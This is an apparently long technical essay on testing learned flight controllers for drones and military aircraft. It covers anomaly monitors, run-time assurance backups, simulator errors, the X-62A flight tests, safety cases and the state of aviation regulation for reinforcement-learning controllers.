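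The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal planned paths and therefore reconstructs abnormal ones badly. When it was detecting instability, 90 to 95 per cent of its alarms were right, and it found 84 to 93 per cent of unstable cases. It predicted danger less well, with at most 74 per cent of alarms right and at most 87 per cent of unsafe cases found. The share of correct alarms would be lower in ordinary use, where unsafe cases are rarer. If half of the test cases were unsafe, these figures imply that about 31 per cent of safe cases set off a false alarm. At that rate, if only one case in 100 were unsafe, fewer than 3 per cent of alarms would be right.

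The average warning came 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle, but the drone was on average only 3.6 metres from the obstacle at that point, a distance it could cover in a few seconds. The long warnings must therefore come largely from drones that hesitated near obstacles. A drone that flies into a wall without hesitating gives no such warning, and 11 to 36 per cent of the unsafe states had no significant instability beforehand.

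The amount of warning needed depends on the vehicle. In simulation, Lee's drone starts to respond to a new velocity command after 0.24 seconds, then approaches the commanded speed with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. If it is told to stop while moving at v metres per second, it therefore travels another 0.74v metres, which is 0.9 metres at 1.2 metres per second and 3.7 metres at 5 metres per second. A warning 0.25 seconds before impact would be too late, because the drone would barely have started to slow down.

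The evidence for monitors of reinforcement learning agents comes from simpler tasks. In *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Zolfagharian (2024) trained a model to predict safety violations from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of future reward for each action. The tasks were balancing a pole, driving a car out of a valley and driving on a simulated highway. Zolfagharian also compared raising the alarm when the estimated probability of a violation passes a threshold with raising it when the upper or lower end of its confidence interval does. Using the upper end gives more time to react but causes more false alarms, because it passes the threshold first.

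### A drone that slows down when its ensemble disagrees

Lee's drone flies through simulated forests with a single forward camera. Its developer trained it by imitation, first on an expert planner's flights and then on the expert's corrections to the drone's own flights, so it is not an example of reinforcement learning either. Five small networks each predict a compressed description of what the camera will see 0.1 seconds later. The uncertainty score is their disagreement,

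σ = [1/(√d · g)] √[(1/5) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²],

where zᵢ is one network's prediction, z̄ is the mean, d = 256 is the number of values in each prediction and g is their typical size in training. The software lets the score rise immediately but fall only gradually, to stop the speed from fluctuating at every frame.

The drone flies at full speed while its score is below a lower threshold. Between that threshold and a critical one, its speed falls linearly from 100 to 50 per cent. At the critical threshold, the drone brakes and hovers. With thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20, for example, a score of 0.15 would reduce the speed to 75 per cent. The lower threshold is the value that 90 per cent of scores stayed below in 360 calibration flights, so the drone slows down about a tenth of the time even in familiar conditions.

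The critical threshold is harder to set. Lee wanted no more than 0.05 false stops per minute, which at 30 decisions a second allows one false alarm in 36,000 decisions. Consecutive scores are also strongly correlated, so a few minutes of flight contain much less information than the same number of independent scores would. Lee therefore set the threshold from the highest score in each calibration flight.

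The calibration did not carry over to the drone's own flights. At the intended rate, an 80-second mission would have 0.07 false stops. In tests the drone stopped 1.0 to 1.5 times per mission, depending on the version, though most stops were very brief and some may have been justified. Distribution shift is a likely cause, because the expert flew the calibration flights. The expert flew in directions outside the camera's view or without a valid depth reading in 3.7 per cent of its decisions, compared with 26 to 36 per cent for the trained versions.

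More seriously, the automatic stop was not active in the last second before any of the 27 crashes Lee traced. With 95 per cent confidence, it would be active before at most 10.5 per cent of such crashes. All five networks receive the same compressed image, so if the compression makes an unfamiliar scene look familiar, their predictions agree and the danger goes undetected. They also predict what the camera will see, so they can accurately predict the view of an approaching tree even as the drone flies into it.

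### Run-time assurance step by step

In run-time assurance, a separate monitor does not need to know how uncertain the policy is. It checks only whether a trusted backup controller could still save the vehicle:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the states that the vehicle could reach by the next check if it followed that command, with allowance for delay, disturbances and sensor error.
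3. It checks whether the backup could keep the vehicle within its limits from all of those states.
4. If so, the vehicle follows the policy's command. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The backup flies until the vehicle has regained a comfortable margin, and then the policy resumes. The margin for returning is larger than the margin for switching, so that control does not pass back and forth many times a second.

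Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely. If the vehicle starts in R and the monitor accepts only commands that keep it there, then by induction it never breaks a limit. A barrier certificate is one way to prove that a chosen set has this property. The argument holds for any policy, even an untrained network that returns random commands. It bounds the failures of the whole system but does not show how often the policy would fail alone or how often the backup will have to fly. The tester has to verify only the backup, the monitor and the vehicle model, which are usually much simpler than the policy. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test learned controllers, also flies with separate safety limits.

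The monitor must switch to the backup controller early enough for the backup to keep the aircraft safe. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 50 metres, and its backup can pull up at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. In a descent at 10 metres per second, the aircraft loses 5 metres during the delay and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres in the pull-up, so the monitor must switch at 65 metres or higher. At 20 metres per second, it loses 50 metres in total, so the monitor must switch at 100 metres or higher.

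After the uncertainty score failed to prevent crashes, Lee added a shield, a set of fixed rules that corrects the policy's commands and sometimes flies the drone itself. One rule made the drone climb whenever it was below 0.8 metres. The simulator counted any height below 0.3 metres as hitting the ground. In two pilot missions the drone hit the ground while descending at 2.8 to 3.3 metres per second, a speed at which it would cover the half metre between those heights in less than 0.18 seconds. If the drone responds to vertical commands as slowly as to horizontal ones, the climb command could not have taken effect in time.

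The shield also stores the position of every obstacle the camera has seen in the last 15 seconds. It limits the drone's speed towards each one to the smaller of 1.5h and √(6h) metres per second, where h is the drone's distance in metres from the edge of a 0.55-metre safety radius around the obstacle. Lee proves that a drone that follows these limits exactly never enters the radius around a single stationary point. The proof does not apply to the simulated drone, which responds late and has many obstacles around it, and Lee states that the shield carries no safety guarantee.

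A backup can itself be unsafe. In 36 pilot missions, the first version of the shield cut crashes from 27 to 11, but 10 of those 11 happened while the shield was flying the drone. Some may already have been unavoidable when it took over, but there is strong evidence that the shield was at fault. Eight of the ten collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera, and in all eight crashes where Lee could measure the direction of travel, the drone was moving in a direction the camera did not cover. The revised shield backed away more slowly and applied its obstacle limits to its own manoeuvres. Crashes fell to nine, seven of them under the shield's control.

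The full test covered 180 missions. With the revised shield, the best version of the drone raised its success rate from 21 to 52 per cent, and its crash rate fell from 72 to 22 per cent. The policy had not changed, and without the shield it would crash as often as before. All six trained versions succeeded in between 43 and 52 per cent of missions, which suggests that the shield matters more than the policy. Lee proposes to test this by putting the same shield on a simple controller that flies straight towards each waypoint.

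Missions that ran out of time rose from 3 to 23 per cent because the shield slowed the drone whenever it moved in a direction outside the camera's view. The drones that ran out of time had typically reached 71 per cent of their waypoints. An earlier rule limited speed to 1 metre per second when the ensemble disagreed. It was active for 18 seconds per mission, and Lee removed it because it made flights run out of time. A test report should therefore count unfinished missions separately and state how often and for how long the backup was in control.

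In a swarm, each monitor must also allow for the motion of the other drones. Two such drones approaching head-on at 1.2 metres per second need about 1.8 metres to stop, in addition to their own size. A monitor that treats the other drone as stationary allows only half of that distance, so the drones can collide even though each backup works perfectly when tested alone.

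## Checking simulation results in real flight

Suppose a simulator shows that a policy can hold a small aircraft on its path in crosswinds of up to 15 metres per second, where the rudder reaches its stop. If the real rudder is 10 per cent weaker than the simulated one, it reaches its stop at about 13.5 metres per second, and the aircraft can't hold its path in some winds that the simulator showed it could handle. More simulated flights would give a more precise estimate of the simulator's limit but would not correct this error. The published fault tolerance of the Citation controllers of Dally and van Kampen and of Homola also comes from simulated flights, so it calls for the same caution.

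Learned policies are especially sensitive to simulator errors because training reinforces whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that policies trained for longer did better in simulation but often worse on the real drone, although the data on this were incomplete.

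### Common errors in flight simulators

Delay is the time between a measurement and the resulting movement of a control surface or motor. A delay of τ seconds adds 360fτ degrees of phase lag to an oscillation at f cycles per second. At one cycle per second, 10 milliseconds add 3.6° and 100 milliseconds add 36°, which would use up most of a 45° phase margin. A policy trained without this delay may react too strongly and make the real aircraft oscillate.

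Actuators also have limits that simple simulators omit. A control surface that moves at 60° per second needs half a second to travel 30°. If the simulated surface moves instantly, training may produce a policy that switches rapidly between extremes. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) note that such switching can be the best strategy in a simulator but draws high currents and wears out real actuators.

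Near stall, the airflow separates from the wing and lift stops rising with the angle of attack. The forces then depend on how the aircraft has just been moving, so coefficients measured in steady wind-tunnel flow can be wrong in a fast manoeuvre. Bøhn and colleagues started most of their simulated flights well away from stall because they trusted their model most there. This was sensible for training, but their simulator is poorly suited to measuring the policy's limits near stall.

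Besides random noise and constant offsets, a real sensor can drift or deliver measurements at irregular intervals. Bøhn and colleagues simulated both errors, but many simulators add only independent noise at each step.

### Quadrotors and a small fixed-wing aircraft

Early evidence from small aircraft shows that simulation results can be badly misleading. Members of the same research group as Mysore and colleagues developed Neuroflight, a system for training quadrotor controllers. It produced dozens of policies that flew well in simulation, but only one was controllable on the real drone, and the developers had to find it by trial and error in basic flight tests.

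Mysore and colleagues suspected the training reward. Neuroflight added up separate rewards for accuracy and smooth control, so a policy could make up for rough control with accurate tracking. They multiplied the rewards instead, so that a low value for either one reduced the total. They also trained with constantly changing commands that resembled a pilot's, and gave the policy its own previous command as an input. The table compares the results with those of a conventional controller, which they tuned separately for simulation and for flight:

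| Controller | Mean error in simulation | Mean error in flight | Motor current in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11.41°/s | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A |
| Best Neuroflight policy | 7.30°/s | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A |
| Newer policies, average | 6.75°/s | 4.20°/s | 5.86 A |

The errors are differences between the commanded and actual rotation rates. The best Neuroflight policy's errors looked acceptable in simulation and in flight, but it drew about four times as much current as the newer policies and overheated the motors, so the researchers had to limit its test flights. A failure condition based only on tracking error would not have detected this problem. The same training method had consistently given smooth control in simulation. All three controllers also tracked better in flight than in simulation, so a simulator can make a controller look worse as well as better.

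Mysore and colleagues say that 100 per cent of the newer policies were flight-worthy, but don't say how many they flew. If they flew ten, up to 26 per cent of policies trained this way could still be unflyable, at 95 per cent confidence. The improvement over Neuroflight is much more certain. If one policy in 24 was flyable before, the chance of three successes in a row would have been less than 1 in 10,000. But "flight-worthy" is a fairly loose standard. Some of the policies suddenly disturbed roll or pitch when the pilot commanded a large change in yaw, and the pilot had to correct it.

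Bøhn and colleagues tested a learned attitude controller on a 3.8-kilogram fixed-wing aircraft in Norway in September 2021. They had built their simulator mainly from wind-tunnel measurements, and their method could produce a flyable policy from as little as three minutes of simulated flight. The pilot handled take-off and landing without the policy and could take over at any time with a switch.

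In the first field experiments, the aircraft oscillated so strongly that the researchers had to halve the policy's commands to keep it in the air. They suspected that the simulator overestimated the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching, and cut that parameter to a tenth of its value, but this helped only a little. They then ran a policy trained with a short delay in a simulator with a longer one, and saw similar oscillations. A new policy, trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds, flew with almost no oscillation.

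Training with a 100-millisecond delay solved the problem, but this doesn't prove that delay was the cause. Bøhn and colleagues had estimated the real delay at about 10 milliseconds and believe that 100 is far too high. Training with a long delay produces a gentler policy, which would also cope better with other errors in the model. The simulator might therefore give a misleading answer if a tester used it to find the longest delay the aircraft can tolerate, even though policies trained in it fly well.

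Two other faults appeared only in flight. The aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the policy had learned to counteract a twisting effect from the propeller that the simulator overestimated. In a brief test, the aircraft rolled more evenly with a policy trained without this effect. The aircraft also settled at a constant offset from the commanded angles. The researchers tried several changes to the controller and its training, but none fully removed the offset, so they compensated by shifting the commands.

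They conclude that the policy performed comparably to ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot. The responses were similar apart from the offset, but the two controllers were not tested under equal conditions. The aircraft suffered structural damage after the ArduPlane runs, while the policy was not in control, and the policy flew it after a repair with a new wing and duct tape. The policy also flew in frequent gusts and an average wind of about 12.5 metres per second. These flights are good evidence that the policy tolerates changes in the aircraft, but they cannot show which controller is better.

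### Comparing simulated and flown trajectories

Mysore and colleagues compared simulation and flight in two ways. For the first, they took 160 half-second segments from flight recordings. For each segment, they started the simulator in the same state as the real drone and played back the recorded motor commands. This replay doesn't use the policy, so any difference comes from the vehicle model or the measurements. After 0.003 seconds, the simulated and real rotation rates differed by an average of 3.05° per second, and the difference kept growing.

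For the second comparison, they played back only the pilot's commands and let the policy fly the simulated drone. The policy corrects some of the model's errors, so this replay shows how much the errors matter in closed loop. The average difference was 6.48° per second.

A tester needs to replay a flight in simulation both with the recorded control commands and with the policy choosing the commands. The replay with recorded commands drifts away from the real flight even when the model is fairly good, because small errors accumulate and nothing corrects them. When the policy is in control, it may happen to compensate for a serious model error, which can hide the error until a gust or a fault leaves the policy with too little control authority to compensate.

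Mysore and colleagues argue that the model only has to be accurate for about 0.003 seconds, because the policy receives new measurements 730 times a second. To check this, they added the policy's average tracking error to the average error from the first replay. This predicted an average difference of 9.80° per second in the second replay, with a standard deviation of 2.43. The measured average was lower, as they expected, but the standard deviation was 6.06, two and a half times the prediction. The difference also spiked during aggressive manoeuvres. Their argument therefore holds for the average but not for the extremes, where failures are most likely. A useful comparison reports the largest difference in each flight, separately for gentle and aggressive manoeuvres.

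Comparing predicted forces with those measured in flight can show which part of the model is wrong. Bøhn and colleagues moved the control surfaces back and forth for 15 seconds at 8 to 12 cycles per second, and calculated the aerodynamic forces and moments from the aircraft's measured motion. The model's predictions differed significantly from the measurements, particularly for the moment that pitches the nose up or down. This test needs only a short flight and is easier to interpret than a trajectory, in which several errors can cancel out.

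### Adding model error to the failure estimate

Replayed flights can also provide a bound on the real failure probability. Let ρₛ be the margin in a simulated flight, ρᵣ the margin in the matching real flight, and g = ρₛ − ρᵣ the amount by which the simulator was too optimistic. If the simulated margin is at least d and the simulator is too optimistic by no more than d, the real flight passes. The chance of a real failure is therefore at most

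P(ρₛ < d) + P(g > d).

For example, suppose an aircraft must stay within 25 metres of its path. It does so in all 3,000 simulated flights, but strays more than 20 metres in 12 of them. The testers then make 59 real flights and replay each in the simulator, and no real flight strays more than 5 metres further than its replay. With an allowance of 5 metres, the first term is at most 0.65 per cent and the second at most 5 per cent, each at 95 per cent confidence. The bound on the real failure rate is their sum, 5.6 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. The simulated flights alone would have given a bound of 0.1 per cent.

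Nearly all of the 5.6 per cent comes from the small number of real flights. 500 clean replays would reduce it to about 1.2 per cent, but more simulation would hardly change it. This is one way to justify a correction like the one Vincent and colleagues add for simulator error, if the real flights sample the same conditions as the simulated ones.

Testers with few flights can instead set bounds on the errors in uncertain parts of the model, such as delay or pitch damping, and estimate a failure rate for each plausible value. A single flight provides thousands of measurements, so it can narrow these ranges considerably. Suppose the data give delays of 20, 40 and 60 milliseconds probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, and the simulated failure rates at those delays are 0.02, 0.1 and 3 per cent. A report should give all three rates instead of their weighted average, 0.8 per cent, because the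 3 per cent rate might be decisive and another test could show which delay is correct.

This approach covers only errors that the model can represent. Bøhn and colleagues modelled their aircraft as a rigid body, so no choice of delay and damping would reproduce a bending wing. If replays in the fitted model still differ from the flights by more than the sensor noise, the model is missing something.

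Measurements from calm flights also provide little evidence of the simulator's accuracy near the failure boundary. Testers can approach the boundary more safely by replacing physical hazards with artificial limits. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes fighter tests with a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet between aircraft. An aircraft that breaks either limit fails the test without hitting the ground or another aircraft.

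### From software alone to a safety pilot

Each stage of testing replaces more of the simulation with real equipment:

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The policy's code | Failure conditions and failure rates within the vehicle model |
| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer and its data links, sometimes the actuators | Slow computing, message delays, lost data, wrong signs or units |
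| Flight with a safety pilot | The whole aircraft | Errors in the aerodynamics or sensor models, vibration, effects that the model omits |

Failures become more expensive to find at each stage, so the long searches and large random samples belong in the first stage. Hardware tests run in real time, so a rig that runs one-minute rollouts around the clock completes 1,440 a day. If none fails, that is enough to rule out a failure rate above about 0.2 per cent. Hardware tests mainly check that the policy behaves on the real computer as it did in software. A good test replays the same observations in both and compares the commands.

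Comparisons between controllers should also use the same hardware. Bøhn and colleagues ran their policy on a small computer connected to the main autopilot by a serial link, which could add delay. They ran the ArduPlane control laws on that computer too, so that any delay would affect both controllers.

Developers of learned controllers for the X-62A tested them in simulation before live flight, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Shield AI. Shield AI required its agents to win more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones before they could fly live.

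DARPA, the US defence research agency, saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage of flights with smaller aircraft, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The full-size X-62A gave more relevant data, but losing a small uncrewed aircraft would have cost much less. Skipping the stage was reasonable mainly because the X-62A already had a safety pilot and a proven protective system.

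### The X-62A flights

Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the aircraft carried algorithms from several developers, and engineers could switch between those of two research programmes in minutes. The test points varied the starting conditions and used simulated opponents.

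The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. DARPA did not describe the differences or say how large they were. Shield AI gives one example from its early test flights, in which pilots found that the AI closed in on the other aircraft too aggressively. Engineers limited its closing speed according to distance and retrained it. The company claims that precision and safety improved immediately, but publishes no measurements.

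This example may have little to do with errors in the simulated physics. The policy could well have been just as aggressive in simulation, where there was no one on board to report it. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a similar gap. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the developers added them before live flight. In both cases the written requirements were incomplete, and a more accurate simulator would not have fixed that.

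In September 2023, the X-62A flew the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a human-piloted aircraft. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in total, while the magazine reports 21 before the dogfights. Hefron declined to give the outcomes because they are classified.

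Even a perfect record over 21 flights of the same software would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. But the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. Some of these changes may not have affected the policies, but the record still cannot serve as a reliability test of the final version.

A separate system of "safety trips" protects the aircraft during these experiments. It monitors over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022.

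Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that all of these test flights counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He also called the AI agents "completely unproven robots". Both can be true because run-time assurance protects the aircraft however good or bad the policy is, so the low risk is little evidence of the AI's quality.

For the same reason, the absence of pilot takeovers is weaker evidence than it appears. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but does not say how often the automatic system intervened. A policy could trip that system several times without a pilot touching the switch. The number of trips and takeovers for each software version would be much better evidence about the policy, and could be published without revealing who won.

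The later Have Remy tests on the same aircraft concerned missile evasion. Participants told Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and ran them through simplified, randomised simulations. In a statement quoted by The Aviationist (2026), the company says its engineers tested updates within hours and sent them to the aircraft, confident that it would perform as expected. That confidence would be easier to assess if the company published its predictions for each test point beside the flight results.

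### The 2026 fighter tests

Until recently, the X-62A's AI did not use live sensor data about its opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed this as a limitation in 2025, along with the lack of uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, in the HAVE HEAT test, an AI agent used data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft to intercept a real T-38 jet. This was important because real sensor data can contain errors that nobody thought to simulate.

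The widely reported figure of 27 intercepts in eight flights appears in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a press release from Lockheed Martin, which supplied the sensor and the agents. The release calls the intercepts successful but doesn't give the number of attempts. Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives neither the figure of 27 nor the number of attempts. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) repeats the figure of 27 but also omits the number of attempts.

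A success rate can't be calculated from this without the number of attempts. If the agent made 27 attempts, it succeeded every time, but its failure rate could still be as high as 10.5 per cent. If it made 40, it succeeded in 68 per cent. Attempts within one flight are also not fully independent. If each of the eight flights is instead counted as one trial, and all went perfectly, the upper limit on the failure rate is 31 per cent.

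Lockheed Martin also does not define success. It says that the agent flew the aircraft into a tactical intercept position, but gives no required distance, angle or time. It does not explain how its engineers trained the agent either, so the test may not be evidence about reinforcement learning. A company vice president said the test showed that the AI can "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The published figures support the claim that it can do this, but not that it does so reliably.

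A parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the aircraft and tried improved safety rules that stop an autonomous system from exceeding limits set by its operators. These rules could matter more than the intercepts for later programmes, but Kohler gives no results for them, such as how often they intervened or whether they ever acted too late.

DARPA and the Air Force have also begun to fly AI agents on standard F-16s modified under a programme called VENOM. In its July announcement, DARPA (2026) says that the modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged and that a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The announcement does not mention automatic safety trips like the X-62A's, or report the number of flights, pilot takeovers or failed test points. James Valpiani, then the programme manager, was more cautious than Lockheed Martin's vice president,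 saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

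## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Someone who has to approve a learned controller may have a simulated failure rate, data from a few hundred real flights, a list of hazards and a proof about the backup controller. A safety case combines such evidence with a claim about the system and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 2,995 simulated flights without a failure support a claim about real flights only if the safety case includes an argument that the simulator is accurate enough.

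### A safety case for an invented survey aircraft

Suppose an operator wants to survey farmland with a small fixed-wing aircraft flown by a learned policy with fixed weights. The operator claims that at most 1 per cent of flights stray more than 50 metres from the planned path, far enough to spoil the survey. The operator also claims that the aircraft never crosses a virtual fence 200 metres from the path, beyond which people live. A monitor hands control to a conventional autopilot before the aircraft reaches the fence.

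| Supporting claim | Method | What it bounds | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written limits cover the ways a flight could do harm | Hazard analysis | No number; it determines what counts as failure | The analysts missed no important hazard |
| Wind stays at or below 12 m/s | Records of 1,000 earlier flights, none in stronger wind | Flights in untested wind: at most 0.3% | Future sites and seasons resemble past ones |
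| The simulated aircraft stays within 40 m of its path | 2,995 random simulated flights without a failure | Simulated failures: at most 0.1% | The runs are independent and match the conditions of use |
| The simulator understates the deviation by at most 10 m | 500 real flights, each replayed in simulation, with no larger error | Flights with a larger error: at most 0.6% | The real flights sample the same conditions |
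| The aircraft never crosses the fence | Proof about the monitor and backup | Every flight of the model, whatever the policy commands | Sensor errors, delay and vehicle behaviour stay within the proof's bounds |
| The aircraft carries the tested network | Comparison of the installed file with the tested one | No number; it ties the results to this version | The software around the network is also unchanged |

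A flight can stray more than 50 metres only if the wind is too strong, the simulated deviation exceeds 40 metres, or the simulator's error exceeds 10 metres. The chance of this is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6, or 1.0 per cent. Each of these three percentages is an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, but their 5 per cent chances of error add up, so the confidence in the total is 85 per cent. Raising that confidence to 95 per cent with the same limits would take about 37 per cent more data of each kind, including roughly 180 more real flights.

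A reviewer should start with the assumptions. If the 500 real flights all took place in one calm month, they provide little evidence about the simulator's accuracy in a wind of 12 metres per second, although the arithmetic stays the same. The proof that the aircraft will not cross the fence also depends on its assumptions. If the position sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 10,000, the aircraft could cross the fence on that flight.

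A safety case does not determine whether 1 per cent is acceptable. The operator can decide how many spoiled surveys to tolerate, but the regulator has to decide how much risk to people beyond the fence is acceptable.

### What the aviation authorities require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on machine learning in a series of Concept Papers. In November 2025 it also began making rules, proposing what it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint development standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a roadmap, and the US Department of Defense has Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

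| Document | Status in late 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Added only in Issue 03 | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August | Included | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement |
| EASA rulemaking proposal | Draft; comments closed in March | Planned for later | Not mentioned in EASA's summary |
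| ARP6983/ED-324, issue 1 | Draft; due on 31 December | Left to issue 2 | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap | Published plan, not a regulation | No separate category; a frozen policy counts as "learned AI" | Research topic |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binding on the department | No separate rules | Changes from learning require new tests |

None of the aviation documents in the table is a binding rule for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, though general safety regulations still apply to the aircraft. The European proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It applies to systems that assist a person or work with one, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper covers only the same two levels.

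A policy that flies a drone without human supervision seems to belong to Level 3, "advanced automation". EASA (2026) added this level and reinforcement learning in its proposed Issue 03. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had still not responded to the comments on its rulemaking proposal. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. Until then, the developer of such a policy has draft guidance but no specific rule to comply with.

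The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is narrower. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first issue covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, and only functions up to design assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A primary flight controller on an airliner would therefore exceed the limit. For small drones, the FAA's roadmap suggests that level D may be enough even for systems whose failure could cause loss of control. A reinforcement learning controller on such a drone would then be excluded only by its training method.

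This exclusion has a good technical reason. The draft relies partly on requirements for data quality, and an assessor can inspect the examples used to train a supervised network. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions affect which states occur in training, so the assessor has to examine the simulator and the reward instead. A developer could train a second network to copy the policy from recorded commands, and might describe this copy as supervised learning. But the copied commands would be no safer than the originals, so an assessor should ask where the examples came from.

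EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group web page lists a separate report, due in June 2027, on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard. The standard's due date has already moved from June to December 2026, so these dates may change again.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned AI", whose behaviour is fixed before use, from "learning AI", which continues to change in service. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. These require a manufacturer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the design reduces the effects of any failure to an acceptable level.

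This is hard to show for a neural network. Conventional software assurance traces each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for thousands of learned weights. Engineers may also be unable to list a network's failure modes in advance. The FAA suggests stress-testing the network extensively, then testing the system and the whole aircraft. For now, it settles the requirements with companies project by project, and wants to gain experience with experimental aircraft and small drones first. This is sensible, but a company cannot tell from the roadmap how many test runs would be enough.

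### US defence rules and the 2023 criticism

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A learned autopilot that steers towards a target chosen by an operator would not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The weapon might therefore avoid the senior review, but the test requirements would still apply. Those requirements set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of runs.

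*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing or sustaining AI. The Air Force traditionally tested systems in two separate phases. Developmental tests check whether a system meets its technical specifications, and operational tests check whether representative users can carry out a mission with it. The report concluded that this sequence fails for AI, because deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and need repeated retraining.

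The committee wanted aircraft to record data that engineers could use for retraining. The engineers would then test the new model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. The committee also expected some units to retrain and retest models in the field, where data links may be poor. Simulated tests might be feasible there, since 2,995 runs at one second each take about 50 minutes, but a unit could hardly repeat 500 real flights.

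Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and addresses part of the criticism. The department can revise its manuals and directives without new legislation, so an assessor should check for later amendments. The technical problem remained open in September 2025, when the US Army was still funding research on metrics and methods for testing machine learning in armaments, including the qualification process described next.

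### Two frameworks presented in September 2025

Senczyszyn and colleagues presented their Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process at a systems engineering workshop. It has seven steps:

1. Write the requirements for the learned component.
2. Implement a learning algorithm and a simulation environment.
3. Define the reward, the costs and the safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate and validate it.
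6. Compare the trained policies and qualify one.
7. Integrate it into the system and use it.

Developers repeat the process for each candidate algorithm and add requirements as they learn from its use. They analyze the hazards of learned policies at the same time. If the analysis reveals unsafe actions, they can train on harder conditions, change the reward or restrict how the vehicle may operate. Restricting operation is sometimes the best choice because it leaves the network unchanged and the existing test results valid.

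The process puts the steps in a useful order, but the presentation gives no required success rate or number of runs for qualification. The analyst has to divide the mission into subtasks by hand, and Senczyszyn and colleagues list automating this as future work. The policy chosen in the sixth step needs new test runs, because luck may have raised its score in the comparison.

*Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025), presented at the same workshop, proposes choosing tests according to risk. The tester first lists the risks from the stage of development, the application, the learning algorithm and the interactions between the AI and the rest of the system, then finds test methods and metrics that reduce each risk. The paper's example is electronic warfare, but the approach could also work for a flight controller.

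The tests build on one another. Applied to an aircraft, the framework would begin with the ordinary hardware and software, continue with the learned policy, and then cover the policy together with the actuators, the monitor and the pilot. The last level is the schedule, which depends on how the system changes:

- A static system needs one test at the end of development.
- A system with periodic updates needs periodic tests.
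- A system that learns in service needs nearly continuous tests, with criteria for when to start one and a baseline for comparison.

Lanus and colleagues warn that testers will miss faults if tests are less frequent than updates. If a developer retrains a policy every night and tests it once a week, six of every seven versions fly untested. The framework still leaves the hardest decisions to the tester, who must judge how serious each risk is, how much a test would reduce it and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

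### Approving the policy or the bounded system

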